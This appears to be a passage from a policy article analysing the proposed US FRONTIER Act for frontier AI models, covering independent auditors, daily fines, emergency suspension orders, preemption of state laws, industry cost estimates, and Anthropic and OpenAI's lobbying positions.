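The last step resembles the repeat measurements that helped make pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest. But developers would still choose and pay their IVOs. The bill would also shield IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. A careless IVO could lose its licence but would risk almost no money, which is Weil's objection to California's version.

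The IVO would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test can be easy to pass. In the running example, the expected harm without the $200 million precaution is $1 billion. A model with $5 billion in expected benefits would pass without the precaution, even though the precaution would halve the expected harm. Under a better test, the IVO would also ask whether any further precaution was worth its cost.

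### Daily fines and emergency orders

A developer could be fined up to $1 million for each day a breach continued. If it promised the $200 million precaution in its framework and then left it out, the maximum fines would exceed the saving after 200 days. This makes the penalty much stronger than the one in SB 53, which doesn't explain how to count violations. But the bill doesn't clearly require a developer to carry out the IVO's recommendations, so a developer might avoid a fine by replying on time and honestly describing an inadequate plan.

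The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could take effect immediately and would last up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, less than a fifth of the $55 million a day the hypothetical developer would earn by staying online. People who wilfully violated an order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

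These orders would be the only way for the federal government to stop a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as they did with Claude Fable 5. They could still act within hours, but would have to explain in writing why they couldn't give the developer notice.

### What states would lose

Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three subject areas. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets, which could weaken a state's argument that a law already in force isn't new.

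States could still enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers, so California's public nuisance claim against OpenAI would probably survive. They could also protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

The ban on state rules covers every AI developer, while the federal duties that would replace those rules begin at 10^26 operations. The Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms made smaller models dangerous, California couldn't require their developers to report incidents, and federal officials would need a new law to do so.

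Section 9 has no delayed start, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. States might therefore have to stop enforcing their laws months before federal requirements replaced them.

### From a freeze to a floor

Obernolte and Trahan first proposed the Great American AI Act, a draft published in June 2026 that would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers in 42 states opposed the freeze in a letter.

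The July bill covered fewer subjects but had no expiry date. It won over some critics of the draft. One of them, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revision that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, an approach she calls "floor preemption". She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

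By then, the midterm elections had given Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

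Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). A bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January has to start again. In the new Congress, Trahan may still need Republican support, because Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, too few to override a presidential veto on their own. The White House has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

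A floor would also raise the question of which law is more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide. Comparing the July bill with state rules shows why the answer matters:

| Subject | State rule or proposal | July version of the FRONTIER Act | Which is more protective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report an incident | 15 days in California | 72 hours | Federal |
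| The same, as California's expert panel proposed | 48 hours | 72 hours | State |
| Compliance audit | Yearly in Illinois from 2028 | Yearly, starting one year after the bill becomes law | Much the same |
| Maximum fine for a repeat violation | $3 million in Illinois | $1 million a day | Illinois for a violation of one or two days, federal after three |

If courts compared whole laws, a state could keep a weak rule because another part of its law was strong. Comparing them rule by rule would avoid this, but developers would have to follow a mixture of state and federal rules, which supporters of a single national standard want to prevent.

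### The commercial case for one rule

A developer that operates nationally may have to prepare several versions of the same report, hire an auditor for each state and track different deadlines. If states also define a safety incident differently, lawyers have to examine each event several times, perhaps while engineers are still trying to contain it.

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) quotes Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warning that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, adds that preemption becomes harder the longer Congress waits. Duplicate rules could hurt small companies most, because a start-up pays the same legal fees as a large company but from a smaller income.

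These are good reasons to harmonise forms and definitions, but the existing frontier laws cause less duplication than the argument implies. New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from California's law, and OpenAI has already designed one framework for all three. A developer can usually follow the strictest deadline everywhere.

The number of state AI bills, which industry groups often cite, is a poor measure of what the FRONTIER Act would simplify. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). But state AI laws also cover subjects such as deepfakes, privacy and employment, and Section 9(b) of the act would leave many of those laws in place.

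### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. The trade group lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, as CFO Dive points out. Only $39 billion of the saving would come from cheaper government purchases. The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue, which CCIA calculates in three steps:

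1. Without state rules, businesses adopt AI faster.
2. Faster adoption makes them more productive, so the economy grows.
3. The government collects more tax from the larger economy.

Federal taxes equal roughly 17% of US economic output, so preemption would have to add more than $3 trillion of output over the decade, or nearly 1% of the total, to bring in another $561 billion. That is a large gain to attribute to removing rules, many of which have never come into force. If the true gain were a tenth as large, the extra tax revenue would be $56 billion and the total saving $95 billion.

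The estimate also varies widely with CCIA's assumptions. In another analysis, Wagener, the group's chief economist, puts the saving at up to $269 billion over a decade, with $65 billion from purchasing and up to $204 billion from taxes. Neither estimate includes the cost of any accidents that state rules would have prevented.

Even if the $600 billion figure were right, it would be weak evidence about the FRONTIER Act. S&P Global (2025) links the figure to a ten-year pause on state and local AI rules in general. Most of the loss could come from slower adoption by hospitals or banks, while the frontier laws apply to a few developers.

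The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, relies on a similarly broad comparison. Crenshaw cites a projection that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in economic output because of its AI law. That law concerned discrimination by AI systems, not catastrophic risk, and Colorado replaced it in May 2026.

### What compliance might cost a developer

Independent estimates of what these laws cost a frontier developer are hard to find, but even a high estimate would be small compared with a large developer's revenue. If the hypothetical developer employed 100 people to comply, at $400,000 each, and spent $10 million on auditors, the total would be $50 million a year, or 0.25% of its $20 billion revenue. Doing all this work separately for four governments would cost $200 million, or 1%.

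By comparison, the delay in the running example would cost the developer $1 billion in sales. A large developer therefore has much more to lose from a rule that makes it wait than from paperwork, which is unlikely to be its main commercial worry.

A company could enter the bill's large tier with just over $50 million in revenue over three years, or about $17 million a year. Spending $5 million a year on compliance would take 30% of that revenue, but it would add at most 1.5% to the company's AI budget, which would be at least $333 million a year. The company's investors could afford the cost, though they might get less research for their money.

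Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, says the bill targets only a "handful of companies" and spares start-ups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The bill would spare most start-ups, but not every young company with rich investors. SB 53's higher revenue threshold exempts some companies from the heavier duties that the federal bill would impose on them.

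### What states can test

Supporters of state laws reply that nobody yet knows the best way to regulate frontier AI, so states should try different approaches. Illinois has already combined disclosure rules like California's with audits, and California's panel has proposed emergency shutdowns. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill that combined safety plans, child protection plans for popular chatbots, and a right for whistleblowers to sue. The bill died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

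A three-year freeze would have stopped much of this. A freeze that began when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 would have lasted until September 2028. The Illinois audit law, the attack on Hugging Face and the panel's proposals all came within the first 14 months. AI also changes quickly. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in only four years, models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

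State experiments have limits. A developer usually offers the same model across the country, so researchers can't easily compare accident rates in states with and without a rule. They can still learn whether a deadline is workable or whether a definition leaves out important incidents, as California's definition did. And if California requires a safer model, people in Texas probably get it too, without having voted for the rule. This is a real argument for a national decision, though Congress could set a minimum standard that states could exceed, which would let the experiments continue.

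The federal government can also discourage states from regulating AI without passing a law of its own. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funds. Colorado rewrote its AI law before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. A state with a small budget may give up a rule it could have defended successfully.

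### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

Anthropic had supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois, but in June 2026 Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough. He compared frontier models to airplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before airlines can use them. His proposal goes further than the FRONTIER Act:

| | FRONTIER Act, July version | Amodei's proposal |
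|---|---|---|
| What outsiders examine | The company's safeguards, at least every six months | Every model above a computing threshold |
| Main dangers | Disasters above a set number of casualties or amount of damage | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three |
| When the government can act | When there is an imminent catastrophic risk | When an outside assessment leads it to find the risk unacceptable |

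Under Amodei's plan, either a government agency or licensed private bodies could do the testing. He also wants protection against political favouritism. The plan would be harder to carry out than the comparison with airplanes suggests because, as Olah said in Rome, engineers understand airplanes much better than AI models. A regulator with the power to block releases might approve a dangerous model because it had passed a poor test, or hold back a safe one.

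In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in return for developers working voluntarily with the federal government. It has since moved closer to Anthropic. Amodei wrote in June that other companies were coming to accept positions Anthropic had long held. In September OpenAI signed the White House Accord, whose members accepted that the law might one day require outside audits, though this is a much smaller concession than accepting a regulator that can block a release.

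Anthropic also has a commercial reason to support mandatory tests, because they would delay its rivals too, but that doesn't make the rule bad for the public.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators and of encouraging state laws that hurt start-ups. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, has also warned about regulatory capture. They worry that an established company can afford to comply with expensive rules, while a start-up or a group that gives its model away may have to stop. The established company then faces less competition, even if the rules do little for safety.

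Anthropic replied that start-ups are among its most important customers, so it would gain nothing by harming them. Amodei also pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its main duties, and that Anthropic had supported this exemption. The argument about customers is only partly convincing, because a start-up that trains a competing model is a rival.

The exemption is a better answer to the charge that Anthropic wants rules mainly to keep out small rivals, since it would then have little reason to support exempting them. The FRONTIER Act's most expensive duty, the IVO assessment, would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, which are the companies that the rules supposedly protect.

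The charge is stronger against Amodei's own proposal. His essay mentions a computing threshold for mandatory testing but no revenue threshold, so a new company might have to pay for tests before it had sold anything. A $20 million test would cost the hypothetical developer 0.1% of its annual revenue, but could use up a fifth of a start-up's $100 million in funding. A regulator would also have good reason to demand more evidence before the release of open-weight models, because nobody can recall them afterward, and their developers often earn little from them. A public fund could pay for small developers' tests, which would reduce the advantage to large companies without exempting dangerous models.

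Lobbying and political spending suggest that the industry is divided over strict AI rules. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, compared with about $26 million for Meta, though these totals cover many subjects besides AI safety. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started with more than $100 million and opposes what it sees as excessive state regulation. In May the trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

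Much of the industry's money has gone towards pushing for fewer state rules. Companies could also capture a regulator by securing a weak national standard that overrides stronger state ones. The FRONTIER Act would make this easier in one respect, because a single official appointed by the Commerce Secretary would write the main rules. A federal minimum standard offers some protection, because states could still set stricter rules if that official became too friendly with the companies.

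### Rivals abroad

Foreign competition limits how much one country can demand of its developers. If an American rule makes a developer wait two months, a Chinese company can use that time to win customers in Brazil or India. The rule might then move some of the risk abroad without reducing it. CCIA also uses competition with China to argue for preemption.

This concern is much weaker for disclosure and audits than for delay. A $50 million compliance cost is too small to determine who leads the field, but a long pause might do so. The US government can also apply its rules to foreign companies that sell to Americans. The FRONTIER Act covers developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", so a foreign company couldn't lawfully avoid the Act's duties in the American market by training its model abroad. The EU takes the same approach, and leading American developers have signed its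 Code of Practice rather than leave the European market.

A foreign open-weight model would be the hardest to stop, because a US order couldn't remove copies on servers abroad. If such a model were available, stopping an American one would protect the public only to the extent that the foreign model was less capable or harder to misuse. Amodei supports export controls on advanced chips, which could preserve that difference for a while by slowing Chinese developers. The controls would also help Anthropic commercially. A lasting limit on the most dangerous models would also need China's agreement.
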